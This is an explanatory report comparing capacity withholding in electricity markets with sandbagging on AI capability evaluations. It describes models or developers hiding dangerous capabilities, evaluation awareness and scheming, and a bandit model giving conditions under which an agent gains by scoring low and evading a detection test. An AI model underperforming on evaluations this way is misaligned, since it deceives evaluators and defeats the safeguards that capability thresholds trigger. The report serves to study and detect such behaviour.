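# Detecting Hidden Capacity: What Electricity Market Monitoring Can Teach Tests for AI Sandbagging

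## Hidden capacity in power plants and in AI models

Capacity withholding means keeping all or part of a working power plant off the electricity market to raise the price. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, whether the model does it itself or its developer arranges it. Electricity regulators have looked for withholding for more than 25 years, a period that includes California's power crisis of 2000, when output that could have sold at a profit was missing from the market. AI testers began looking for sandbagging much later. In both fields, an outsider sees low output and has to work out whether more was possible.

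The comparison between power plants and AI models is this report's own. No published study seems to make it at length, so any judgement about what carries over from power markets to AI is an argument rather than an established finding.

### How a wholesale power auction works

Utilities either generate their electricity or buy it from other producers. In large parts of the United States, they buy it through auctions run by the regional grid operator. Power plant owners send the operator offers, each with an amount of output in megawatts (MW) and a price. The operator sorts the offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them in order until supply meets demand. ISO New England, in *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set in the Wholesale Energy Markets*, calls this ranking the economic merit order. It goes through the ranking again every five minutes as demand changes.

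In a competitive market, ranking plants by their offers comes close to ranking them by marginal cost, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (one megawatt for one hour). For a coal or gas plant, that cost is mostly fuel. But the two rankings can differ. According to Penn State's course page *Uniform Price Auction*, suppliers in a deregulated market have no real obligation to offer at cost.

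The most expensive plant that the operator needs sets the price for every plant whose offer succeeds. *RTO in America*, a public guide from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), gives an example with three plants. Plant A offers 600 MW at $50 per megawatt-hour, Plant B offers 300 MW at $100 and Plant C offers 150 MW at $150. When demand is 500 MW, Plant A covers it alone and the price is $50. At 825 MW the operator also needs Plant B, and both plants receive $100. At 975 MW all three plants run and receive $150, although Plant A would have accepted $50.

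Most trading takes place a day ahead, which gives large plants time to start up. A second, real-time market then handles any differences from the day-ahead plan, including those caused by plant breakdowns.

ISO New England defends the single price by arguing that it rewards honest offers. If an owner offers power at cost, the plant runs whenever the single price covers that cost, and the owner receives that price even when it is higher than the offer. Asking for more than cost risks leaving the plant idle and earning nothing. FERC is more guarded and notes that not everyone accepts the justifications in all circumstances. The argument works only if each owner is too small to move the price, and several features of electricity make that hard to ensure.

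Buyers barely respond to price from one hour to the next, so demand is a vertical line in the Penn State diagram. Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*, add that most markets have no economical way to store electricity on a large scale, and that transmission lines limit how much power can come in from elsewhere. When supply runs short, the operator therefore has to call on the next plant in the merit order and pay its price. Xu and colleagues stress that a company can profit from this without having a large market share or withholding much power, which is why conventional measures of market power often miss it.

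The point about storage is weaker than it used to be. Energy Central's *NERC 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* reports that 14.7 gigawatts of battery storage have been added since the summer of 2025, citing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid. Batteries can help with a daily peak, but NERC does not consider them a solution to long, widespread events such as major winter storms, Utility Dive reported in June 2026.

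### Withholding, outages and deratings

FERC's three plants show why an owner might be tempted to hide capacity. Suppose that each plant's offer equals its cost and that demand is 825 MW, so the price is $100. The owner of Plant A then reports that a fault has taken out 100 of its 600 MW. Plants A and B can now supply only 800 MW between them, so the operator needs Plant C for the last 25 MW, and the price for everyone rises to $150. Plant A sells less power, but its margin over cost for the hour rises from $30,000 to $50,000, while the buyers' bill rises from $82,500 to $123,750. If the fault is real, the market has worked properly, because the higher price reflects a real shortage, but if the owner made it up, buyers have paid an extra $41,250 because of a false report. The offers, dispatch and price are the same in both cases.

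Regulators call the false report physical withholding, which means keeping a working generator, or part of its capacity, off the market when running it would be profitable at the going price. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid and power markets, lists several forms in *Conduct Warranting Mitigation* (2023), part of its market rules. An owner might falsely declare that a fault has forced a plant out of service. It might decline to offer the plant when declining would make no sense for a company without power over the price. It might also change the plant's stated operating limits without a physical or competitive reason, or run the plant below the level NYISO has instructed. The definition in NYISO's earlier *FERC Electric Tariff* (2002) begins in nearly the same words.

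Economic withholding has the same effect but works through price. The owner of Plant A could offer all 600 MW but ask $200 for the last 100. The operator would buy from Plant C instead and set the price at $150, as before. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, describes such offers in its *Guidance on the Application of REMIT*, which covers the EU's rules against energy market manipulation. It defines them as offers at or above the market price that do not reflect marginal cost, including opportunity cost. For example, the owner of a hydroelectric reservoir has a limited amount of water and may fairly ask a high price now if it expects a better one tonight.

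A regulator can check for an inflated offer by comparing the offer with an estimate of the plant's costs. To detect a false outage, someone has to find out whether the equipment was really unable to run. A low score on an AI test is closer to the false outage.

ACER does not treat withholding as a breach in itself. It asks national regulators to establish whether the company could influence the price, and then whether it had a legitimate technical, regulatory or economic reason for withholding the capacity. High prices are not an offence if they result from fair competition. For physical withholding, the second question is usually harder to answer, because the company tends to cite a breakdown.

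A forced outage is an unplanned shutdown that the owner attributes to a fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, *Outage (forced)*, counts an outage as forced if the owner could not reasonably have delayed it for more than 48 hours after finding the problem, given "a strong commercial desire to do so". This engineering category therefore includes a motive, because classifying an outage requires imagining an owner who badly wants to keep the plant running.

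A derating, or "derate", is a declared reduction in the output that a plant can deliver. NERC's *Derate Event Reporting* (2025), training slides for the people who file these reports, treats it as a partial outage. Running below full load because the operator asked for less does not count. Deratings occur more than twice as often as full outages, because plants carry spare equipment and can lose a part without stopping. In one exercise from the slides, a unit has eight pulverizers, the mills that grind its coal, and needs six for full load. Losing one pulverizer is therefore not a derating, but losing a heater drain pump is. A derating can count as "forced" even if staff can postpone the reduction for days, as long as it comes before the end of the next weekend. Because deratings are frequent, partial and somewhat flexible in their timing, they look like better cover for withholding than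 a complete shutdown would be.

Real faults are also common. According to Utility Dive's account of NERC's 2026 reliability review, the forced outage rate of conventional plants reached 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% in the past. Power Magazine explains that NERC calculates the rate by adding up the hours that units lost to forced outages and deratings, weighting them by capacity, and dividing by the total hours of service, outage and derating. Coal units and combined-cycle gas units (which use the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine) accounted for most of the rise. Most large coal units are more than 40 years old, and their designers did not expect them to start and stop as often as they now must. So when such a unit drops out on an afternoon when electricity prices are high, an investigator has good reason to think the fault may be real.

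The owner's own staff compile the records of these events from control-room logs. Some errors in the records are honest mistakes. In its slides, NERC warns of mistyped figures, wrong start and end times, and software with the wrong value for how much the unit can produce.

A market monitor checks all this. It watches a power market for abuse and is often independent of the market's operator. In New York, NYISO and a Market Monitoring Unit share the work, and they also watch for harmful conduct that the rules do not yet list.

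### Capability evaluations and sandbagging

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Many evaluations measure general skill at mathematics or programming, but the ones that matter most for safety measure dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes these tests as a common trigger for safety plans and cites policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Such plans use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. If a dangerous model scores below the threshold, the developer may release it with too little protection, and neither users nor outside experts will know anything is wrong.

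A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or training that a tester uses to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails a programming task when it gets one bare question may pass when it gets worked examples, somewhere to run its code and several attempts. Neither a model's ability in this sense nor a power plant's capacity is a single fixed number. NERC separates a unit's maximum capacity from its dependable capacity, which allows for losses due to ambient conditions, and it does not count those losses as deratings. Evaluators also have to state the conditions under which a model got its score.

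Sandbagging occurs when a model's score stays low even though the model has the ability being tested. Taylor and colleagues define it as a model concealing its true capabilities, and they attribute it to sources that differ widely in who, if anyone, intends the result.

**A developer may hide a model's capabilities.** Taylor and colleagues mention bad actors who train a model to defeat dangerous-capability tests. Researchers imitate this with password-locked models, which they train to perform badly unless the input contains a secret password, so a tester without it sees a weak model. A dishonest developer that runs its own evaluations might not need special training. It could use poor prompts, leave out the tools and stop after one attempt, then report the result as the model's limit.

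**A model may hold back on its own**, without anyone asking it to or knowing about it, because training has left it with a goal that a low score would serve. Taylor and colleagues recount that by 2025 other researchers had already found most of what this requires in leading models. The models could behave differently under evaluation, which requires evaluation awareness, the recognition that they are being tested. They could adjust their performance to pass for a less capable system. In scenarios researchers had built to test for scheming, they also schemed, pursuing a goal by deceptive means.

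**Training may suppress an ability by accident.** Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge through "unlearning", but shallow unlearning can stop the model from showing the knowledge without removing it. Training against refusals carries a similar risk. If a developer penalises a model for openly declining requests, the model may learn to accept every request but do some of them badly. Under a strict definition, accidental suppression is not sandbagging, because nobody intends the low score. Taylor and colleagues still include it, and the distinction makes no difference at first to an evaluator who has only the score.

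The reason for a low score affects how to respond, even though an evaluator can try to elicit a model's true ability without asking why the first score was low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has had its own staff both hide sandbagging models and try to detect them, argues in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that the reason matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. A dishonest developer calls for penalties and outside testing, while a botched training run calls for better training. A model that deceives on its own initiative may be unfit for release even after testers have recovered its full score.

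### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

A market monitor and an AI evaluator both observe output but want to know capacity, which they cannot observe. The party being observed knows the most about its capacity and may gain if the observer underestimates it. Asking that party tells them little, because it will give the same answer whether or not it is honest.

Taylor and colleagues require a detection method to avoid both missing models that sandbag and accusing models that do not. A power regulator faces the same two risks. If it penalises owners whose plants really have broken down, it gives them a reason to run faulty equipment. But a missed case is probably worse, relative to a false alarm, in AI testing than in power markets. An owner who withholds capacity undetected takes money from buyers, and a regulator that discovers this later can make the owner pay. A missed dangerous capability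 could lead to harm that no later penalty repairs. That seems a fair reason to accept more false alarms in AI testing than a power regulator would tolerate, at least where an alarm leads to further testing and not an accusation.

| | Power plants | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on output | Known engineering, with costs that outsiders can estimate | Poorly understood, and hard to predict from the design |
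| Who may hold back | The owner | The developer, or the model itself |
| Motive | Profit | Commercial for the developer, uncertain for the model |
| Repeating the observation | Nobody can run a past hour again | Testers can copy the model and rerun the test |
| Looking inside | Inspectors can examine the equipment, sometimes after the repair | Testers with access can study the model's internal activity and retrain it |

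The top row shows the largest advantage of monitoring power plants over testing AI models. Xu and colleagues call estimating generation technology and costs straightforward and well understood. An analyst who knows a plant's fuel, its efficiency and the market price can say with some confidence whether it should have been running, and can look for an explanation if it wasn't. There is no comparable way to calculate the score a model should reach on a test of, say, hacking skill.

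In the lower rows of the table, AI evaluators have the advantage. An evaluator can put the same question to the same model with and without signs that it is in a test, as many times as the budget allows, and compare the answers. A market monitor cannot rerun an evening peak with the same turbine and a different price to see whether the fault still occurs. The evaluator can also train a copy of the model on the task to see whether the ability appears. These methods all require access to the model, and AISI notes that the more promising ones need deeper access than outside testers often get.

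The analogy fits developers more closely than it fits models. A developer that arranges a low score is much like the owner of Plant A. Both are companies with commercial interests that outsiders can roughly estimate. Their employees write emails and keep records, and a regulator can impose duties on them and fine them for violations. In this comparison, the model corresponds to the plant, which has no stake in the outcome.

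The comparison with power markets is weaker when a model holds back on its own initiative, because the model being tested is then also the party with the motive. Power markets have no equivalent, since a plant's owner decides whether to report a turbine as broken. Financial records can't reveal a model's interest in a low score, and a fine would fall on the developer, which may know as little about the sandbagging as the evaluator does.

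## Theory: when hiding capacity pays

### The profit condition

Withholding capacity can pay only if the company keeps other capacity running and earns more on it. A company that shuts its only power plant gains nothing from a higher price because it has nothing left to sell. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) states this condition in *Appendix 4.1*, an analysis of market power among British generators. The company gains extra margin on all the plants it still runs, but it loses the profit that the idle plant would have made and sometimes has to pay to start it up again.

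In symbols, let a company produce G megawatts at a cost of c dollars per megawatt-hour, and let the market price be p. The company withholds w megawatts, which raises the price by Δp. Ignoring start-up costs, it comes out ahead if

Δp × (G − w) > (p − c) × w

Suppose a company has 1,000 MW of capacity that costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run. When the price is $50, running all of it for an hour earns a profit of $20,000. If the company idles 100 MW and the price rises to $60, it gives up $20 on each idle megawatt, or $2,000, but earns an extra $10 on each of the remaining 900, or $9,000. Its profit for the hour rises to $27,000.

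All the plants in this example cost the same to run. A company whose plants have different costs would do better to idle the most expensive one that still makes money. If the idle 100 MW had cost $48 to run, the company would have given up only $200. The capacity most worth hiding is therefore barely profitable, so a small error in an investigator's cost estimate can change whether idling it looks legitimate or suspicious.

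The price also has to rise, and it may rise in jumps. In the CMA's model of Britain in 2012 and 2013, almost all the opportunities came at the step in the merit order from coal plants to more expensive gas plants. A company could gain by removing enough coal capacity for gas to set the price, but small further cuts after that achieved nothing.

### Forward contracts

The example assumes that the company sells all its output at the price for that hour, known as the spot price. But most generators sell much of their output months ahead through forward contracts, which fix the price, so a later rise in the spot price earns them nothing on that part.

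Suppose the same company had already sold 800 MW forward at $50. If it runs everything, it still earns $20,000. If it idles 100 MW, it earns $20 on each of the 800 MW under contract and $30 on the 100 MW it has left to sell at $60. The total is $19,000, so withholding has cost it $1,000. With F for the amount sold forward, the condition becomes

Δp × (G − w − F) > (p − c) × w

For this company, idling 100 MW stops paying once it has sold more than 700 MW ahead.

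Xu and colleagues write the incentive to withhold one megawatt as δ × (G − F) − (p − c), where δ is the resulting price rise, and use it to test the behaviour of German plants hour by hour. A high margin on the idle plant can make the expression negative, and so can having sold more than the company is producing. A company in that position must buy the difference at the spot price, so it wants that price to be low and may even run a plant at a loss to bring it down. Forward contracts usually cover a flat quantity for a month or a year, while production changes hourly, so the same company can want a high price in the evening and a low one at night.

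Some historical evidence supports the theory. Twomey, Green and colleagues (2005), in *A Review of the Monitoring of Market Power*, quote a study of California's crisis in which the one supplier without significant signs of withholding had apparently sold most of its capacity forward. They also describe the contracts that governments often gave to newly privatised generators, which reduced the incentive to manipulate the spot market. The British generators could still move the price while under these contracts, and the problem of market power came back when the contracts came up for replacement in 1993.

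A company might still withhold today to raise the price of its next forward contracts. The CMA thought this unlikely to work, because buyers would have to believe that the company would keep withholding, and once it had sold its output at the higher forward price, it would be tempted to run its plants. Twomey and colleagues report that buyers pay extra for a fixed price when spot prices are volatile, so a generator with market power has a reason to create volatility. One study found evidence of this in Britain between 1994 and 1996. I think forward contracts remove most of the incentive to withhold in the hours they cover, but not necessarily the incentive to influence the next round of contracts.

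Paying generators to make capacity available can also reduce withholding. In New York, generators can sell capacity in a separate auction and must then make it available to the energy market. *Incentivizing Investment and Reliability* (Guo, Kroer and colleagues, 2023) models the two markets together and finds that the capacity payments prevent significant physical withholding when demand is relatively high.

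### Screens for market power

Regulators have turned this logic into screens, quick calculations that pick out the companies and hours worth watching. The most obvious screen, market share, works badly. Twomey and colleagues note that during California's crisis, no single supplier held 20% of the market under some definitions. FERC normally saw no market power below that level.

The usual refinement is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. In a standard model of competition, dividing the HHI by the price elasticity of demand gives the markup over cost as a fraction of the price. (The elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%.) Ten equal companies have an HHI of 0.1. Bodnar (2020), in *Five Empirical Essays on Antitrust and Regulatory Affairs*, cites estimates of 0.004 to 0.006 for the hourly elasticity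 in Germany in 2015. Dividing 0.1 by 0.005 gives a markup of 20 times the price, which is impossible for a plant with positive costs. Newbery (2008), in *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets*, calls the HHI's results implausible for electricity unless the analyst adapts the index to account for contracts.

Market share also stays the same when demand changes. **The pivotal supplier test** brings demand in by asking whether the market could manage without a given company. A company is pivotal if

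company's capacity > total capacity − total demand

The answer is only yes or no, so a company that is one megawatt short of being pivotal passes. California's grid operator developed **the residual supply index** (RSI) to measure how close a company comes:

RSI = (total capacity − company's capacity not under contract) ÷ total demand

When the residual supply index (RSI) is below 100%, the market can't meet demand without the company. The operator found that, on average, prices in California came close to competitive levels when the RSI was about 120%, so a company could apparently influence the price well before it became indispensable.

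Neither measure includes the cost of running a plant, so neither can show whether withholding would pay. Bataille, Bodnar and colleagues (2019), in *Screening instruments for monitoring market power*, proposed **the Return on Withholding Capacity Index** (RWC) to fill that gap. Bodnar's dissertation, which includes the paper, gives the formula as

RWC = Δp × (company's running capacity − 1) ÷ market price

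Here Δp is the price rise from withholding one megawatt, and the numerator is the company's gain on the rest of its fleet. The company loses at most the market price on the idle megawatt, and only if that megawatt costs nothing to run. An RWC of 1 or more therefore means a strong incentive to withhold, whatever the plant's costs. If the RWC is below 1, an analyst needs to know the plant's margin to judge the incentive.

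The table applies these screens to the example company in a market with 10,000 MW of capacity. Demand is 9,500 MW in the evening and 7,000 MW at night. The night price is $35, and each megawatt withheld raises it by only $0.002.

| | Evening, nothing sold forward | Evening, 800 MW sold forward | Night, nothing sold forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pivotal | Yes | Yes | No |
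| RSI | 95% | 103% | 129% |
| RWC | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Change in hourly profit from idling 100 MW | +$7,000 | −$1,000 | −$320 |

The forward sale changes only the RSI, because the RWC formula has no term for contracts. An analyst who relied on the RWC alone would flag a company that would lose money by withholding capacity.

The example also makes withholding look more profitable than it usually is, because it assumes that each megawatt withheld in the evening raises the price by 10 cents. Bodnar and her co-authors estimated an average increase of less than a tenth of a eurocent for Germany and Austria in 2016. At that rate, a company with 1,000 MW would gain less than one euro for each megawatt it idled, so withholding would be profitable only with a very large fleet or a barely profitable plant. The largest of the four companies they examined had an RWC above 1 for 4 to 12 hours of the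 year, depending on the estimation method, and the other three never did.

Economists also disagree about how well the RSI predicts prices. Bodnar cites research on European markets that found it a significant factor in markups. In *What Does the Evidence Really Say about the Residual Supply Index?*, Arnedillo reviewed an analysis of the major EU markets and argued that the RSI's apparent success may have come from modelling errors.

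### Opportunity and guilt

In a recent German case, companies had the opportunity to withhold capacity, but investigators found no evidence that they did. The country's five largest producers hold 55% of conventional generation, according to *Monitoring Report 2025* (2025) from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. In the same announcement, Andreas Mundt, head of the federal cartel office (the Bundeskartellamt), warned that this share did not reflect the companies' growing power, because plant closures had made the remaining plants indispensable more often. The cartel office presumes that a company is dominant if the market cannot do without it in more than 5% of the hours in a year. RWE and LEAG exceeded that threshold between May 2024 and April 2025, according to Reuters (2026), and Bayern Innovativ's *Cartel office warns of increasing concentration of power* puts RWE well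 above it.

That period includes several days in November and December 2024 when there was little wind or sun and prices reached €936 per megawatt-hour, against an average of about €79 for the year. Bundeskartellamt and Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of the investigation into price peaks in short-term electricity trading* (2025) covers five of those days. The cartel office asked whether RWE, LEAG and three other producers had used all the capacity they reported as available, and whether the capacity they reported as unavailable really was. Nearly all the available capacity had run. On two of the most expensive evenings, the five companies left an average of about 170 MW and 410 MW unused, mostly storage or flexible plants with very high costs. The office checked the reasons for each outage and found no evidence of false reports, but said it could not be certain about every outage.

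A screen that exaggerates the opportunities to withhold capacity can be more reliable when it finds none. The CMA's model ignored forward sales and the time that plants need to start and stop, and it assumed that companies knew demand and their rivals' costs exactly. These simplifications all exaggerated the opportunities to withhold. The CMA therefore treated a result showing no profitable opportunity as good evidence that market power was probably absent, but a positive result as a reason to investigate further. The number of opportunities fell sharply when the CMA removed those that real plants could not have used.

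### A bandit model of sandbagging

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, similarly ask when a capable AI model would do better by scoring low. They start from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards. In the "survival" version, the game ends if the agent's total reward falls too low. Dyer and colleagues reverse this, so that the game ends if the total gets too high.

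The agent first takes a test of T rounds, picking an action in each, and the tester scores each result for danger. The agent wants to do dangerous things, so the danger score is also its reward. The tester keeps a running total of the scores, h. If h reaches a threshold, the tester shuts the agent down or retrains it, and in the model the agent loses all the reward it has accumulated. If h stays below the threshold throughout the test, the developer releases the agent. It then spends T′ unsupervised rounds on the most dangerous action, which earns an average of μ per round.

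The agent's expected total is therefore its reward during the test, plus its chance of passing multiplied by T′ × μ. Dyer and colleagues prove that, when h is close enough to the threshold, the agent will choose the action most likely to keep it below the threshold if

β × (h + T′μ) ≥ ε

This rearranges their formula. β is the smallest improvement in the chance of passing that the cautious action offers over any alternative. The bracket contains what the agent would lose by failing, and ε is an upper limit on the reward it could lose during the test by being cautious. The condition has the same structure as the one for power plants. Like the company with its idle plant, the agent gives up something on the test to protect a larger reward elsewhere.

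In the simulations, the agent has five actions with average scores from 78.4 down to 2.4, and the test lasts 50 rounds. The agent gives up about 76 points each round it chooses the safest action instead of the highest-scoring one. If 100 unsupervised rounds follow, passing is worth 7,840 points, so raising the chance of passing by one percentage point roughly makes up for one round's loss. With a threshold of 1,000 points, the optimal agent takes its highest-scoring action for about 5 to 10 rounds and then switches to a mixture of weaker ones. With a threshold of 200, it switches to the safest action sooner and uses it more.

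### The statistical test

Dyer and colleagues use the model to build a test that needs only the sequence of scores. They calculate how probable the sequence would be if the agent were sandbagging optimally, and how probable it would be if the agent were incompetent and could manage only the least dangerous action. The test rejects sandbagging if the second probability exceeds a chosen multiple of the first.

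Suppose the optimal sandbagger would take its favourite action in the first round. That action scores 90 with a probability of 75%, while the least dangerous action does so with a probability of 1%. A first score of 90 is therefore 75 times as likely from the sandbagger as from a model that takes the least dangerous action. In a round where both would take the least dangerous action, the score doesn't help distinguish them.

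In this test, the evaluator presumes that the agent is sandbagging and clears it only if the scores are convincing enough evidence that it isn't. A power regulator, by contrast, has to show that an owner withheld capacity. Presuming sandbagging seems reasonable for dangerous capabilities, because it lets the evaluator limit how often a sandbagging agent passes.

With a threshold of 500 points, the test distinguished the sandbagger from the incompetent agent almost perfectly, however long the unsupervised period. With thresholds of 200 and 100, it got worse as that period grew, and at 100 it could become almost useless. A strict threshold and a large reward for passing push the sandbagger towards the safest action in every round, which is what the incompetent agent does. This is a problem because an evaluator would want the strictest thresholds for the most dangerous skills. Dyer and colleagues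 suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the test is or how much freedom might follow.

Even the good results depend on the agent gaining something from dangerous behaviour during the test, because this leads it to use some of its allowance early, which shows in its scores. A model that gained only from what it could do after release would lose nothing by playing safe from the first question, and its scores would match those of the incompetent agent. The test also requires the evaluator to know how likely each action is to produce each score, which is easy in a simulation and much harder for a real model. Dyer and colleagues ran no experiments on language models, and they acknowledge that an advanced agent might recognise the test and sandbag in a way it doesn't detect.

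### What the theories predict

Both theories predict shortfalls where they would change an outcome. They predict that a company withholds when a small cut in output would raise the price and it has plenty of unsold output to sell at that price, and that a model underperforms when its score could cross a threshold and a lot depends on the result. Neither has a reason to hold back when doing so would change nothing, so a strategic model might do badly on a test of hacking and well on an ordinary programming test that draws on similar skills.

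The theories also suggest a similar remedy. A forward contract works by making the seller's income depend less on the spot price. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be to attach fewer consequences to the score, for example by keeping the same supervision after release whether the model scores high or low. In the bandit model, this means reducing T′. However, it would work against the purpose of a capability threshold, which is to reserve the strongest safeguards for the models that need them.

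In electricity markets, an analyst can estimate most of the terms in the withholding condition in dollars, although forward sales are often confidential. For an AI model, the analyst must first assume what the model wants. Dyer and colleagues assume that it wants danger points, and a different assumption would give different predictions. A developer that arranges a low score avoids the cost of safeguards and delays, but loses whatever business a stronger-looking model would have brought in. It should therefore want to hide the model's dangerous skills and advertise the rest.

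A model may underperform without any strategy, as when training accidentally suppresses an ability. This can happen on the same subjects where the theory predicts sandbagging, because developers concentrate unlearning and similar training on dangerous subjects. Power markets have a similar problem, since plants may break down more often when high demand makes them work hardest. Twomey and colleagues suggest that a correlation between breakdowns and profitable hours can justify an investigation or, depending on the burden of proof, serve as initial evidence of abuse. An AI evaluator can go further by keeping the task the same and changing only what the model believes will follow from its score. A strategic model should perform differently when that belief changes, while a model that has lost access to a skill through training should do equally badly either way.

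## Evidence that rules produce: must-offer duties, capability tests and inspections

Investigators can work out where to look by identifying which companies could profit from hiding capacity, but they still need records to check. Much of the useful evidence exists only because rules require companies to create it.

### The must-offer rule

A must-offer rule requires sellers to offer all available capacity to the market. Without one, an idle plant is weak evidence of anything. FERC's regulations still let a seller decline to offer power unless a tariff or other specific requirement obliges it to, and in that case the seller doesn't have to explain why it declined.

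Under this duty, a plant's owner must offer every megawatt the plant could produce or state a reason for any it leaves out. If the owner of a 600 MW plant offers only 500 MW, it must put a reason on record, for example that a pump failed at 2 p.m. and took out the other 100 MW. An investigator can then ask for the control-room log, the work order and the invoice for the new pump, and can inspect the old one. To hide the capacity, the owner would have to make a specific false statement, which is easier to disprove than silence and is itself an offence, because FERC forbids sellers to give false or misleading information to grid operators and market monitors.

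FERC imposed the must-offer rule on California on April 26, 2001, after almost a year of extreme prices. The rule required generators to offer the state's grid operator, in every hour, any available power they had not already committed elsewhere. FERC exempted hydroelectric plants because their water is limited. In June, it extended the rule to the rest of the western grid. Prices fell sharply that summer, but the fall alone can't show how much the rule contributed, because FERC had also introduced price limits, the state had signed long-term contracts and customers were using less electricity.

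The word "available" caused problems early on. A steam plant can take many hours to start, so one that is switched off has nothing to offer in real time. Its owner could therefore have escaped the duty by shutting it down. In response, California's grid operator required such plants to keep running at minimum output unless it granted a waiver, and it compensated the owners for the cost.

In US capacity markets, the duty now comes with a payment for being available. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, requires existing power plants to enter its capacity auction and requires those that win to offer their output in the daily energy market. An owner can get an exception from the auction by showing, for instance, that the plant will be physically unable to run or that a firm contract commits it to a buyer outside PJM.

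PJM also used to exempt wind, solar and storage from the auction duty. In February 2025, FERC approved ending that exemption, starting with the auction for 2026/2027. Customers who earn money by cutting their demand remained exempt. Exemptions matter more when supply is tight, because a smaller missing quantity can move the price. PJM's supply has become very tight. According to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the capacity auction for 2026/2027 fell 208.7 MW short of its reliability target, and the one for 2027/2028 fell 6,516.6 MW short.

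Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, judged the results of the last three capacity auctions uncompetitive and called structural market power "endemic". It attributed the high prices mainly to demand from data centers rather than to plants missing from the auctions, and estimated that this demand had added $23.1 billion to capacity revenues over the three auctions. A must-offer duty cannot fix a shortage. It also does little against economic withholding, so regulators have to combine it with limits on offer prices.

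### Capability tests and outage reports

The operator needs to know how much a plant can produce to tell whether its owner has offered everything. In New York, generators have to demonstrate their maximum sustained output for the summer and the winter, either in a test or during ordinary operation. The result limits how much capacity the owner can sell.

The owner therefore wants a high result. Operators designed these tests mainly to catch plants that promise more than they can deliver, but the tests also help to detect withholding. If an owner demonstrated 600 MW in June and took payment for it, but says in August that the plant can produce only 500 MW, the owner will have to explain what changed. The June result is limited evidence, because owners can prepare a plant for its test and pick a good day, and the plant may really have deteriorated by August.

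Great Britain relies less on information from the owner. Ofgem, the energy regulator, explains in *Capacity withholding in the capacity market* (2025) that the rules set each unit's capacity value using a standard derating factor for its type of technology. An owner therefore can't lower a gas plant's capacity value by claiming that the plant is unusually unreliable. This makes the values somewhat less accurate, since a worn-out plant and a new one of the same type get the same factor.

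Outage reports cover the days between tests. EU rules require the operators of large generating units to publish outages and deratings of 100 MW or more, normally within an hour, with a reason and an expected end date. Rival traders also read these notices and have their own motives for questioning a strange one. However, the stated reason is often only a word or two, and someone who doubts it will eventually have to visit the plant.

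### The 2001 outage review

FERC's staff investigated plant outages in California shortly before the must-offer order. In the winter of 2000–01, so many plants were out of service that the state had blackouts in a season when demand is usually low. The staff questioned plant operators, examined records and inspected some of the sites. In February 2001, they reported finding no evidence that the companies had scheduled maintenance or taken outages to influence prices. If anything, the companies seemed to have hurried repairs and spent extra money to get the plants back into service.

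The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this work a few months later and concluded that it was not thorough enough to support the staff's finding. The staff had concentrated on whether each plant had a real physical problem, but old plants nearly always have one. An operator who finds a leaking boiler tube may be able to keep the plant running until the weekend instead of shutting it down that afternoon. The leak looks the same to an inspector either way, so finding it shows that the fault is real but not whether the operator chose a convenient time to repair it.

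A better review would have examined how the same operators treated similar leaks when prices were low. The staff's finding also does not cover other months, such as June 2000, when Reliant shut down plants to raise prices, as recordings later revealed.

California later set up a permanent inspection system. A 2002 law led its utilities commission to adopt maintenance and operating standards for power plants, and the commission's staff audit plants for compliance and investigate outages on site. In a case like the leaking tube, a standard gives the inspector something to compare the operator's decision with.

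### Auditing a decision to close

An owner can withhold capacity for years by retiring a plant or leaving a broken one unrepaired. The physical facts may be undisputed in such cases, so an audit has to examine the economics of the owner's decision. NYISO's *Audit, Review, and Penalties for Physical Withholding to Increase Market-Clearing Prices* (2024), part of New York's tariff, covers retirements, deratings and unrepaired outages in the zones where the state's capacity market is most vulnerable to market power.

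NYISO can audit such a decision if the decision could reasonably be expected to affect capacity prices. NYISO asks whether the owner had a "legitimate economic justification" or was trying to raise the price. Under the tariff, leaving a plant broken is legitimate if the owner could not reasonably expect to recover the cost of the repair, including the cost of capital, over the plant's remaining life. NYISO can consider past revenue and maintenance costs, expected income after the repair, the cost of meeting environmental rules and the value of using the site for something else.

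NYISO judges an owner's decision by the information available at the time, which protects an owner whose reasonable forecast turned out wrong. Owners can also ask for a ruling before they close a plant. There is no audit if NYISO has determined that the plant suffered a "catastrophic failure".

The penalty applies if the withholding would raise the capacity price by at least 5% and by at least $0.50 per kilowatt-month. For each month, the owner pays

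1.5 × price increase × (capacity withheld + all its other capacity in the zone)

Suppose a company with 1,000 MW in the zone retires 100 MW without justification, and the price rises from $5 to $6 per kilowatt-month. The company gains at most $900,000 a month on its remaining 900 MW. The penalty is $1.5 million a month, because the formula covers the whole fleet. If the company expects to pay the penalty more than 60% of the time, it would lose money even if the closed plant had been earning nothing. After an adverse finding, it has to keep paying until it shows that reasons other than the price justify its decision.

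### Exit bids in Britain

Britain's capacity auctions start at a high price, which falls in rounds. An exit bid is the price at which a generating unit drops out, so a company can withhold a unit by setting its exit bid too high.

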